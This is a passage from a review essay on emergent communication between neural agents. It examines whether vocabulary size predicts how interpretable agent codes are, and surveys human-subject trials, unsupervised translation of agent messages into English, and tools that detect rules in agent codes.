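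Lazaridou and Baroni suggest that agents could tell 500 categories apart with as few as two symbols by comparing the brightness of patches in the two pictures. One symbol might mean that the target is brighter in the top left corner, and the other that it is darker there. A person who knew this rule could learn the whole vocabulary in seconds, but without it they would see the same symbol used for a beaver in one round and a bayonet in the next, and would probably look for the wrong kind of meaning.

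*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) proved that games of this type can reward completely arbitrary meanings. In the version it analysed, the sender sees only the target. If the sender randomly divides all pictures into 100 equal groups and gives each group a symbol, the target and the other picture belong to the same group 1% of the time, and the receiver has to guess. Otherwise the symbol identifies the target, so a receiver that has learned the groups succeeds 99.5% of the time. Grouping the pictures by what they show would do no better. The proof assumes that the receiver can learn any grouping, but real networks have limits.

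Meanings become less arbitrary if the receiver has to redraw the target. The sender then does best by giving similar pictures the same message, because one drawing can come close to all of them. Ben Zion and colleagues compared this task with one where the receiver only has to pick out the target, using handwritten digits and 10,000 possible messages. Agents that redrew the digits used about 2,524 messages, and images that shared a message almost always showed the same digit. Agents that picked out the target used about 402 messages, which matched the digits much less well.

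Part of that difference is automatic, since a message that covers fewer images is more likely to cover only one digit. Ben Zion and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each code with a random one whose messages covered equally many images. The code that improved most on its random counterpart had only about 287 messages and came from a third set of agents, whose training used the correct digits. So the smallest and largest of the three vocabularies both matched the digits well, and the middle one did not.

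### The same number of symbols with different meanings

*Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, 2021) comes closest to a controlled test of the premise, because its agents used almost the same number of symbols in every version of a game while the symbols' meanings changed a great deal. The sender saw one photograph and sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver had to find that photograph among 128. The agents trained on 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 categories but never saw the category labels. The researchers provided more than twice as many symbols as categories so that the number of symbols wouldn't hint at the number of categories.

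In some versions of the experiment, both agents saw the same photograph during training. In others, each saw its own randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred copy. The agents also either shared a vision network or had one each. After training, all the agents played with about 50,000 new, unaltered photographs, and then with noise.

| Seen in training | Vision networks | Symbols used | Correct on photographs | Correct on noise | Match with categories (nMI) |
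|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical photographs | shared | 2,048 | 92.8% | 84.7% | no better than chance |
| Identical photographs | separate | 2,044 | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Altered copies | shared | 2,046 | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 |
| Altered copies | separate | 2,042 | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 |

Random guessing is right 0.8% of the time, so the agents trained on altered copies could not communicate about noise at all. Agents that see identical photographs can rely on fine details, perhaps the brightness of particular pixels. Cropping and recolouring change those details but usually leave a bird recognisable. When the researchers altered the test photographs too, the agents trained on identical photographs got no more than 2% right, while those trained on altered copies got about 65%.

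The agents that were most accurate on ordinary photographs therefore used symbols with no detectable connection to the categories. A designer who chose between these four systems by performance would pick the one whose code was hardest to interpret.

The last column of the table gives normalised mutual information, or nMI. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing a photograph's symbol reduces uncertainty about its category. Dividing it by the average of the symbols' entropy and the categories' entropy gives a score from 0 to 1.

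Synonyms and vague symbols both lower nMI. For example, four equally common categories have an entropy of two bits. If each category has its own symbol, knowing the symbol removes both bits, and nMI is 2 / 2 = 1. If each category has two synonyms that the sender uses equally often, the eight symbols have an entropy of three bits, and nMI is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. If there are two symbols and each covers two categories, knowing the symbol removes one bit, and nMI is 1 / 1.5 = 0.67.

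A score of 0.58 is only slightly above the 0.5 or so that meaningless symbols would get in this test. With 50,000 photographs and 2,048 symbols, each symbol goes with about 24 photographs. If the sender chose symbols at random, those photographs would come from about 24 of the 1,000 categories. Knowing the symbol would then seem to rule out all the other categories, reducing the uncertainty from about 10 bits to 4.6. Dividing this 5.4-bit reduction by the average entropy of about 10.5 bits gives a score of 0.51.

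This is a rough estimate, not a figure from the paper, and it assumes the sender uses all symbols equally often. The true figure must be slightly lower, because Dessì and colleagues tested their scores against chance and a score of 0.50 passed. More recent work such as *CtD* (2026) reports adjusted mutual information, which corrects for chance matches.

A second measure avoids most of this problem. It compares pairs of photographs that share a symbol by how close their categories are in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. Among agents with separate networks, the average closeness on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.18 with altered copies and 0.08 with identical photographs. The altered copies made the symbols more meaningful, but most symbols were still far from being names for categories.

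Both measures may understate how recognisable the symbols were to a person. When Dessì and colleagues looked at random pictures for the most common symbols, they found themes such as birds on branches, dogs indoors and objects that glow in the dark. English has no single word for any of these, and a symbol for birds on branches scores lower because it covers several categories of bird.

### Varying the number of symbols

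Dessì and colleagues also repeated the version with altered copies and separate networks, whose symbols matched the categories best, using between 512 and 4,096 available symbols.

| Symbols available | Symbols used | Correct on photographs | nMI | WordNet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 512 | 68.8% | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 76.3% | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 2,048 | 2,042 | 81.5% | 0.58 | 0.18 |
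| 3,072 | 2,573 | 81.5% | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 | 2,461 | 77.7% | 0.58 | 0.17 |

The number of symbols in use levelled off near 2,500, which the researchers suggest is the natural number for describing these photographs. The rise in nMI is weak evidence that larger vocabularies matched the categories better, because the score for random symbols also rises, from about 0.36 with 512 symbols to about 0.51 with 2,048, by the same rough calculation as before. WordNet similarity doesn't have this bias, and it rose by half before levelling off. Each message was a single symbol, so an agent with only 512 symbols had to use each one for a wider range of pictures.

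All of these vocabularies are below 6,000, so by Li and colleagues' argument they are all small enough for people. The experiment shows that a small vocabulary isn't enough to give symbols recognisable meanings. It can't show whether a vocabulary above 20,000 would be unreadable, because none of the agents had one.

### When agents have more symbols than they need

The number of symbols made a clearer difference in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, where one agent asks another about the colour, shape or style of an object. With 64 symbols each, the agents developed a code that identified whole objects. Kottur and colleagues then restricted the agents in two steps. In every version, the agents learned to answer perfectly about the objects they had trained on, so their accuracy differed only on new combinations of attributes.

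| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Correct on new objects | What the answers meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | kept | 25.6% | two answers together identified a whole object |
| 3 | 12 | kept | 38.5% | two answers together identified a pair of attributes |
| 3 | 4 | erased between rounds | 74.4% | each answer identified one attribute |

The questioner had three symbols, enough for one per attribute, and the answerer had 12, enough for one per possible value. But the questioner used its first symbol to indicate which two attributes it needed, and its second question served no purpose. Once the answerer knew the two attributes, it had only 16 pairs of values to distinguish. With 12 symbols in each of two rounds, it could send 144 different sequences, which left plenty of room for an arbitrary code in which neither answer meant anything by itself.

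With four symbols, there are exactly 16 sequences for the 16 pairs, which leaves none for synonyms. With its memory erased, the answerer could no longer tell which round it was in or what it had already said, so its reply could depend only on the object and the latest question. The symbols then acquired steady meanings. The question X always asked for colour, and the reply 1 to it always meant blue. When the question was Y, which asked for shape, 1 meant triangle. A person could write out the whole language as three questions with four answers each.

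Kottur and colleagues changed the vocabulary and the memory together, so we can't tell how much of the final improvement came from the smaller vocabulary. Cutting the answerer's symbols from 64 to 12 did not produce consistent meanings on its own. The test was also small, with about 13 new objects and six possible tasks for each.

Even so, having too many symbols does seem to have encouraged the codebook. The agents had 64 symbols, about 300 times fewer than the 20,000 words in the second premise, but this was too many because the game had only 64 objects. The same vocabulary would be small for a game with a million objects.

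Two more recent studies also found that extra symbols can do harm, even in vocabularies far smaller than any human limit. In *Learning to Refer*, Künkele and Dobnik (2025) gave agents between two and 100 symbols to describe objects in computer-generated scenes. In scenes with five objects, several pairs of agents with 10, 16 or 50 symbols learned to communicate, but none with 100 did. The study measured whether agents succeeded, not what their symbols meant, and it had too few runs for firm conclusions.

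*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* tested some populations in which half the agents only spoke and half only listened. In these, two speakers chose the same symbol for the same scene about 81% of the time when ten symbols were available, but rarely when 500 were. The agents with ten symbols failed more often, however. Among agents that took turns speaking and listening, a surplus of symbols did not lead to disagreement.

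### Why scarcity encourages reuse

Resnick, Gupta and colleagues explain the effect in terms of memory in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (2019). With five shapes and five colours, an agent must store 25 entries if each combination has its own code, but only ten if shapes and colours have separate codes. An agent without room for 25 entries has to use the same piece of signal for every red object.

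Reusing the same codes for shape and colour across combinations takes longer messages than giving each combination its own code. With five shapes and five colours, five bits are enough to distinguish all 25 combinations, but encoding shape and colour separately takes three bits each, or six in total. A limit on message length therefore works against reuse, even though limited memory favours it. This complicates the comparison with human vocabulary, because a designer who shortens messages to bring the number of possible messages within the human range may leave too few bits to encode each attribute separately.

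In Resnick and colleagues' experiment, agents described objects with six attributes, each with ten possible values, which gives one million combinations. Twenty bits are enough to give each combination its own string, but giving each attribute its own group of bits takes 24, because each of the six attributes needs four. Perfectly compositional codes appeared only when the channel had room for all 24 bits. A 24-bit format allows 16.8 million messages, more than 800 times the 20,000 words that Li and colleagues treat as within human range. But someone who knew which bits belonged to which attribute would have only 60 values to learn.

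Resnick and colleagues also expected large networks to memorise whole combinations instead of reusing parts, but mostly didn't find this. One exception, a network with 971,400 parameters, got every training example right and every new one wrong. The researchers suspect that having so many examples led even large networks to find the pattern. Agents can therefore reuse parts of messages even when they have plenty of memory, if they have enough examples to describe.

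A small vocabulary also isn't always enough to produce a compositional code. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), agents with a very small vocabulary had to describe how bouncy and slippery things were. Under one training method, only 20% of runs produced a compositional code. With four agents instead of two, every run did. In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (2026), agents that communicated quantities from one to five settled on a separate, arbitrary signal for each. A person could read that code with a dictionary of about five entries, but the dictionary wouldn't help with a sixth quantity, and the agents did not generalise well to new numbers.

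If agents can send only one symbol at a time, they can't combine symbols to make up for a small vocabulary, so each symbol must cover more situations and its meaning becomes broader. This may be why the agents with 512 symbols in Dessì and colleagues' game had lower WordNet similarity than those with 2,048. Broader meanings also fit the celebrity-face results in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, where agents used only about 36 symbols for most of their messages. One symbol tended to go with young, smiling, blond faces, and another with older, grey-haired men. A person could learn these meanings, but would need a phrase for each and would often see faces that fit only part of it.

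Codes with reusable parts seem easier to learn. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) trained new receivers on existing agent languages and found that, for most message formats, the receivers learned more compositional languages faster or generalised better from them. The receivers were neural networks, so this is only indirect evidence about people.

### Large vocabularies that people read easily

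Language models have large vocabularies and produce text that people can read. They handle text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The developer fixes the set of tokens before training, just as the designer of a signalling game fixes the available symbols. According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), most sets contain between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088 tokens for the set that both models use.

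OpenAI's set has about ten times as many items as the 20,000 words in the second premise, and nearly three times as many as the 71,400 word forms that a typical 20-year-old knows. English speakers still read these models' output as easily as other English text, so vocabulary size doesn't decide whether people can interpret a language.

People can read a language model's output without learning its tokens because a program joins the tokens into ordinary writing before anyone sees them. OpenAI built its token set by byte-pair encoding, which merges pieces of text that often occur together, so the tokens spell out words that people already use. *The Life of a Token* reports an average of about 1.25 tokens per word. The model then learns from human writing to use those words much as people do.

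The number of tokens in a vocabulary can change while the text stays the same. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a model whose developers expanded its vocabulary to about 128,000 tokens after training it. Each new token stands for an exact sequence of old ones. The larger vocabulary encodes Hindi in about 2.4 times fewer tokens and Vietnamese in about 2.6 times fewer, but a reader sees the same Hindi sentence in either encoding.

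Token vocabularies also differ widely in size between models. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 32,000 tokens for Llama 2 (2023) and about 152,000 for Qwen2.5 (2024). This nearly fivefold difference is no reason to think Llama 2's English is easier to read.

Counting a system's units doesn't tell us how many meanings a person has to learn. Tokens are not words, and the reader has to understand English, whose vocabulary they already know. A defender of the comparison could make this point about tokens, but the same objection applies to counting 4.3 billion bit-strings as words.

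The comparison with human vocabulary works better for units whose meanings a person would have to learn one by one. If agents invented a code with 201,088 unrelated symbols and used them all, someone learning 2,500 a year would need about 80 years to learn them all.

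## Whether people can understand and use agent messages, with and without aids

Researchers can also test the fifth premise directly by giving people agent messages and seeing how well they do. Li and colleagues ran such a trial in Predator-Prey, where four agents hunt together. Each message was four bits long, so only 16 different messages were possible.

### Choosing messages from a map

Li and colleagues recorded what trained agents observed and the message each agent sent at that moment. They then used t-SNE to arrange the observations on a flat map, with similar observations close together, and labelled each point with its message. Points in the same cluster tended to have the same label. During a hunt, a person saw where one agent's current observation fell on the map and chose the message that seemed most likely from the labels around it. The other three agents chose their own messages.

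Over 20 episodes, the team did slightly worse when a person chose the messages than when the trained agent did, but better than with random messages. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in estimating the right message from the map. They don't report how many people took part. They ran 200 episodes each with the agent and with random messages, so the human average is the least certain of the three.

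The person didn't need to know what any message meant. If the surrounding points were labelled 0110, then 0110 was a good choice, whether it stood for nearby prey or for something no person would notice. A simple program could have done just as well by copying the nearest label. The trial shows that people can send suitable messages using a map, but not that they can interpret the messages they receive.

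The study by Li and colleagues used only 16 messages, too few to test a limit near 20,000 words. Copying a label needn't become much harder when the label is longer, so the same method might work with 32-bit strings if neighbouring points still shared labels, though Li and colleagues did not try this.

### Arranging symbols by meaning

Two other experiments tested symbols whose positions, unlike those of one-hot messages, reflect their meanings. In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Mycal Tucker and colleagues gave agents ten symbols and let training adjust each symbol's position in a two-dimensional space. The agents communicated about photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. They lost less reward for mistaking one animal for another than for mistaking an animal for a vehicle, which encouraged them to place the symbols for animals close together.

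The researchers then showed such a map to 253 online workers. Eight symbols had English labels, such as "dog" or "ship", and a ninth had none. The workers had to decide which of two photographs the unlabelled symbol stood for, and they chose correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the positions came instead from a language model's representation of the English category names, workers scored 66%, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

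The 70% is an average over five separately trained sets of agents. Workers scored between 70% and 79% with four of them and 49% with the fifth, whose agents had not learned the game well or separated animals from vehicles. The choice was also easy, because one photograph always showed an animal and the other a vehicle. Workers only had to see which group the symbol was closer to, and might have done much worse choosing between a cat and a dog. The researchers had also used labelled examples to train the agents to give each category its own symbol, so the agents developed only the symbols' positions on their own.

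In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) added a learning period and a group of people using one-hot symbols, both of which the previous experiment lacked. In their game, a parent who can see only nearby squares searches a nine-by-nine grid for a lost child. The child sends one of nine symbols, each referring to a patch of the grid, and the parent has 20 steps to find the child. The researchers recruited 106 people online and kept the results of 76. Each person played 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child with a trained agent, and had to learn the symbols' meanings by playing.

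All participants saw the nine symbols in the same layout on the screen, so vocabulary size was the same in both conditions. For half the participants, symbols close together tended to refer to patches close together. For the other half, the one-hot group, the researchers shuffled the meanings, so a symbol's position gave no clue to its meaning.

| Average steps per round | Arranged by meaning | Shuffled (one-hot) |
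|---|---|---|
| Both roles | 12.74 | 13.64 |
| Person as child, sending | 13.09 | 14.54 |

Arranging the symbols by meaning helped people send messages, but made no significant difference when they received them. Karten and colleagues suggest that human parents kept exploring after an unhelpful message, while agents did not. Senders' mistakes may also have done less harm when the symbols were arranged by meaning, since a person who picked the symbol next to the right one would probably send the parent to a nearby patch. In the shuffled layout, the neighbouring symbol could refer to anywhere on the grid.

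The evidence that people learned the arranged symbols faster is weaker. Senders in both groups chose more quickly as the rounds went on, and the trend was stronger with the arranged symbols (a correlation of −0.24 between round number and decision time, compared with −0.08 in the other group). But Karten and colleagues did not directly observe teams performing better with practice.

Because both groups had nine symbols, the experiment can't show the effect of vocabulary size. It does show that one code can be harder to use than another of the same size. The arrangement might matter more in a larger code, with more to memorise, but the experiment didn't test this.

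In a second experiment, Karten and colleagues varied how often agents sent messages. They analysed results from 126 people, who each drove a car through a junction where they could not see the other cars. A program turned the agents' messages into warning triangles where cars were likely to be, so nobody had to learn a code. People got through safely in 74.6% of rounds when agents sent messages at every step, 80.1% when they sent about half as many, and 79.1% when they sent about 30% as many. People can do worse when they receive too many messages, even if a program has already interpreted them.

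### Developing a language together

People may also find a code easier if they help to create it. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which 30 people played in pairs and 15 played with Llama 3 70B, a large language model. The players described 27 pictures, which varied in shape, colour and number of objects. Each player first learned made-up labels for 15 of them, such as *watopo* and *pikuku*. The labels were random, so no part of a label referred to a colour or shape.

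After two rounds of study, people in human pairs reproduced about 10% of the labels correctly, or one or two out of 15. Fifteen unrelated words were too many for most of them to memorise in one short session, although 15 words is less than a thousandth of a 20,000-word vocabulary.

Human pairs still learned to communicate. The listener had to pick the right picture out of four, and the pairs' success rate rose from 52% in the first round to 80% in the fourth. They quickly replaced most of the labels they had studied, keeping only parts of them. Some repeated a label to show number, so that *pufepufe* meant two green shapes. Pairs did better when they gave similar pictures similar labels.

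People paired with Llama reached about 66%. Their languages were more like those of human pairs than those of two copies of Llama, with shorter and more varied labels. Llama had a memory advantage because its prompt contained the vocabulary. The experiment covers very few meanings, and its participants could change labels they found difficult, which someone reading messages from trained agents can't do.

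### When the words are already familiar

Knowing all the words doesn't guarantee that people will understand an artificial partner. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested this with ordinary English in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. Two partners took turns describing ten ambiguous figures made of geometric shapes, and after each description the other partner had to pick out the right figure. The 109 human participants played with another person or with the language model GPT-5. The researchers also paired GPT-5 with itself.

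| Pair | Correct in first 10 rounds | Correct in last 10 rounds | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| GPT-5 with itself | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

People mostly used comparisons, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 tended to describe the shapes. In a second experiment, with 142 people, the researchers told GPT-5 to use short comparisons too. Conversations between people and GPT-5 became as brief as those between people and slightly more accurate than before, but these pairs still did worse than human pairs. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need to interpret what they see in similar ways, as well as share a similar style. They tested only one model, and newer ones may do better.

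A smaller trial suggests that shortening messages can make them harder for people to understand. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), 15 people used messages from a GPT model to pick one of ten images of flags. They chose correctly 85% of the time when the model wrote natural descriptions of up to five words, but only 43% of the time when it used a more efficient language limited to one word. A one-word format allows far fewer possible messages than a five-word format with the same words, yet people understood it less well. The messages differed in both style and length, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Another copy of the GPT model did better than people on both kinds of message.

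### Translating messages into English

A translation program could spare people from learning a code. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) trained a program to translate agent messages into English without showing it any correct translations. The messages came from a game in which one agent described a photograph and another picked it out. Each message had six symbols from a set of 64, which allows about 69 billion messages, or 16 times as many as the 32-bit format. The program could therefore work with a vocabulary that Li and colleagues would count as far too large for people.

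The researchers trained the program first on English and then on a large collection of agent messages. They then had it translate sentences from one language into the other and back, and adjusted it to recover the originals more accurately. The method relies on the two languages being used to describe similar things. The researchers gave the program captions that people had written for photographs, but did not tell it which caption belonged with which message.

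Levy and colleagues checked each translation against five human captions of the photograph and used the best match. One of their measures was BLEU, which scores the overlap in word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. They repeated the experiment with four versions of the game, which differed in the photographs the receiver had to rule out.

| Photographs to rule out when the target is a giraffe | Symbols used, out of 64 | BLEU |
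|---|---|---|
| Other giraffes | 36 | 7.4 |
| One from each of several other categories | 42 | 9.2 |
| Random photographs | 44 | 6.9 |
| Similar things, such as cows | 47 | 6.1 |

These scores are low, but messages from untrained agents scored only 0.07, so the program recovered some information. The same method scored 5.7 when translating Chinese captions into English.

Levy and colleagues suggest that wider vocabulary use and less predictable messages may make translation harder. The table only partly supports this, because the code with the most symbols in use had the worst translations, but the code with the fewest had only the second-best. The agents also had to describe different things in each game, which could by itself affect translation. If vocabulary size does affect translation here, it does so between 36 and 47 symbols, far from the limit in Li and colleagues' argument.

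The translations are fluent even when they are wrong. For a photograph of a table with a laptop and another monitor, the program produced "A table with a laptop and a mouse." It described a man in a black shirt as a person in a blue one. Both examples come from a selection of high-scoring translations. In the Chinese test, two zebras walking in grassland became "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." A reader who saw only the English would have no reason to doubt these sentences.

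The translations can mislead more seriously if the agents are not communicating about objects, because the program learned from captions and its translations resemble captions. If a symbol meant that the picture had a lot of green, the program might translate it as "giraffe", since giraffes often stand in front of trees. That translation would often match the human caption, but it would fail when the agent saw a green bus. This is a realistic worry because Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents could communicate about random noise.

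Levy and colleagues also used a program that rates how well a text fits a picture. The best set of translations scored 0.19 on average, compared with 0.15 for messages from untrained agents and 0.29 for human captions. That is less than a third of the way from the untrained agents' score to the human captions' score. Neither this check nor BLEU measures whether the English conveys what the receiver learned from the message.

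For future work, they propose translating a message into English and back into the agents' code, then testing whether the receiver can still use it. This would reveal lost details but could miss a consistent mistake. If the program always translated the signal for zebras as "elephants", and "elephants" back into the signal for zebras, the receiver would choose correctly, but the translation would mislead a human reader. Asking people to pick out the photograph using only the translation would catch that error.

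Each new code also needs a new translator. Translation quality on the same photographs was uncorrelated between codes, even when the codes came from the same game. But training one took about 48 hours, much less time than a person would need to learn a large code.

### Finding rules and related words

Another kind of aid looks for rules that connect parts of messages to features of what the agents see. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* describes a program that takes all the messages about pictures with some feature, such as two filled shapes, and looks for positions where the symbol is always the same. It ignores positions where the symbol is the same in every message, whatever the picture, and reports the remaining patterns as rules.

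The researchers first tried the program on simple pictures of two shapes, which varied in type and relative position. The agents sent ten symbols at a time, but in one set of runs seven of the ten never changed, so a reader could ignore them. When the other three were all 10, the picture contained two different filled shapes. No pattern referred to the shapes' relative position, and from this a designer can see what the agents are failing to communicate. The program found six to ten rules per speaker, depending on how the agents processed images.

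But these agents picked the right picture only 24% to 36% of the time. On photographs of people, animals and round objects, agents succeeded about 95% of the time, and their code was much harder to break down. The program found between 12 and 25 rules per speaker, and in at least one case each rule was a nearly complete message with a single meaning, like a dictionary entry for a holistic code. One combination of seven symbols, for example, went with skateboarding.

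The program checks its rules against features that the researchers chose and labelled in advance. If agents communicate about brightness but nobody has labelled the pictures by brightness, the program can't find the right rule. It can also miss a meaning that agents express with two synonyms, because it looks for symbols that stay the same. For the simple pictures, the researchers discarded messages that made up less than 15% of a speaker's messages about a given combination of shapes, so the rules could miss rare but important signals. They didn't test whether the rules helped people or whether changing a symbol changed the receiver's choice.

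*Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2026) links whole invented words to English. Up to 20 agents built on a language model agreed on names for up to ten images of strange creatures, rocks and objects. A model that represents images and words in the same space then found the English words closest to each image. These words give a reader some idea of what an invented name means, but some descriptions were too broad to identify one image because words such as *rock* and *creature* applied to several. The researchers judged the links by how well the English words seemed to suit the images, which doesn't show whether a reader could use them to choose the right image.

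### Measuring what people can do

These trials suggest three measures that are more informative than a word count. One is learning time, the amount of practice a person needs to reach a chosen level of accuracy. Kouwenhoven and colleagues recorded how much people remembered after a fixed amount of study, and Karten and colleagues recorded how quickly they made decisions, but neither measured how long it took to learn a whole code. Measuring this for codes of 16, 256 and 4,096 messages, some compositional and some holistic, would show how much a code's size affects learning time and whether compositional structure can offset that effect. None of the trials with people varied the number of messages in this way.

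A second measure is how accurately people can predict an agent's actions from a message. Li and colleagues ran a version of this test in Predator-Prey, with a small neural network instead of a person. The network predicted agents' actions from the messages they sent, and did better with longer bit-strings. At 32 bits, its predictions were better than those from continuous messages. A program could therefore get useful information from the format that Li and colleagues called beyond human range, and giving people the same task would show whether they could too. They might find it hard, because Karten and colleagues cite studies in which observers predicted an agent's next action no better than chance in *Ms. Pac-Man* or a very simple strategy game, even with explanations on the screen.

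The third measure is how well a team performs when a person replaces one agent. A useful score compares this result to the team's results with random messages and with the trained agent. If a team earns 10 points with random messages, 20 with the agent and 18 with the person, the person has achieved 80% of the agent's improvement over random messages. This score makes results from different tasks easier to compare.

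But teams can succeed without understanding each other. *Successful Misunderstandings* points out that most studies don't check whether agents that coordinate also interpret signals in the same way. The same could happen with a human partner, since a parent who ignores the child's message may still find the child by searching. Researchers can test for this by secretly shuffling the messages in some rounds, as Kharitonov and colleagues did with agents, and checking whether the person does just as well.
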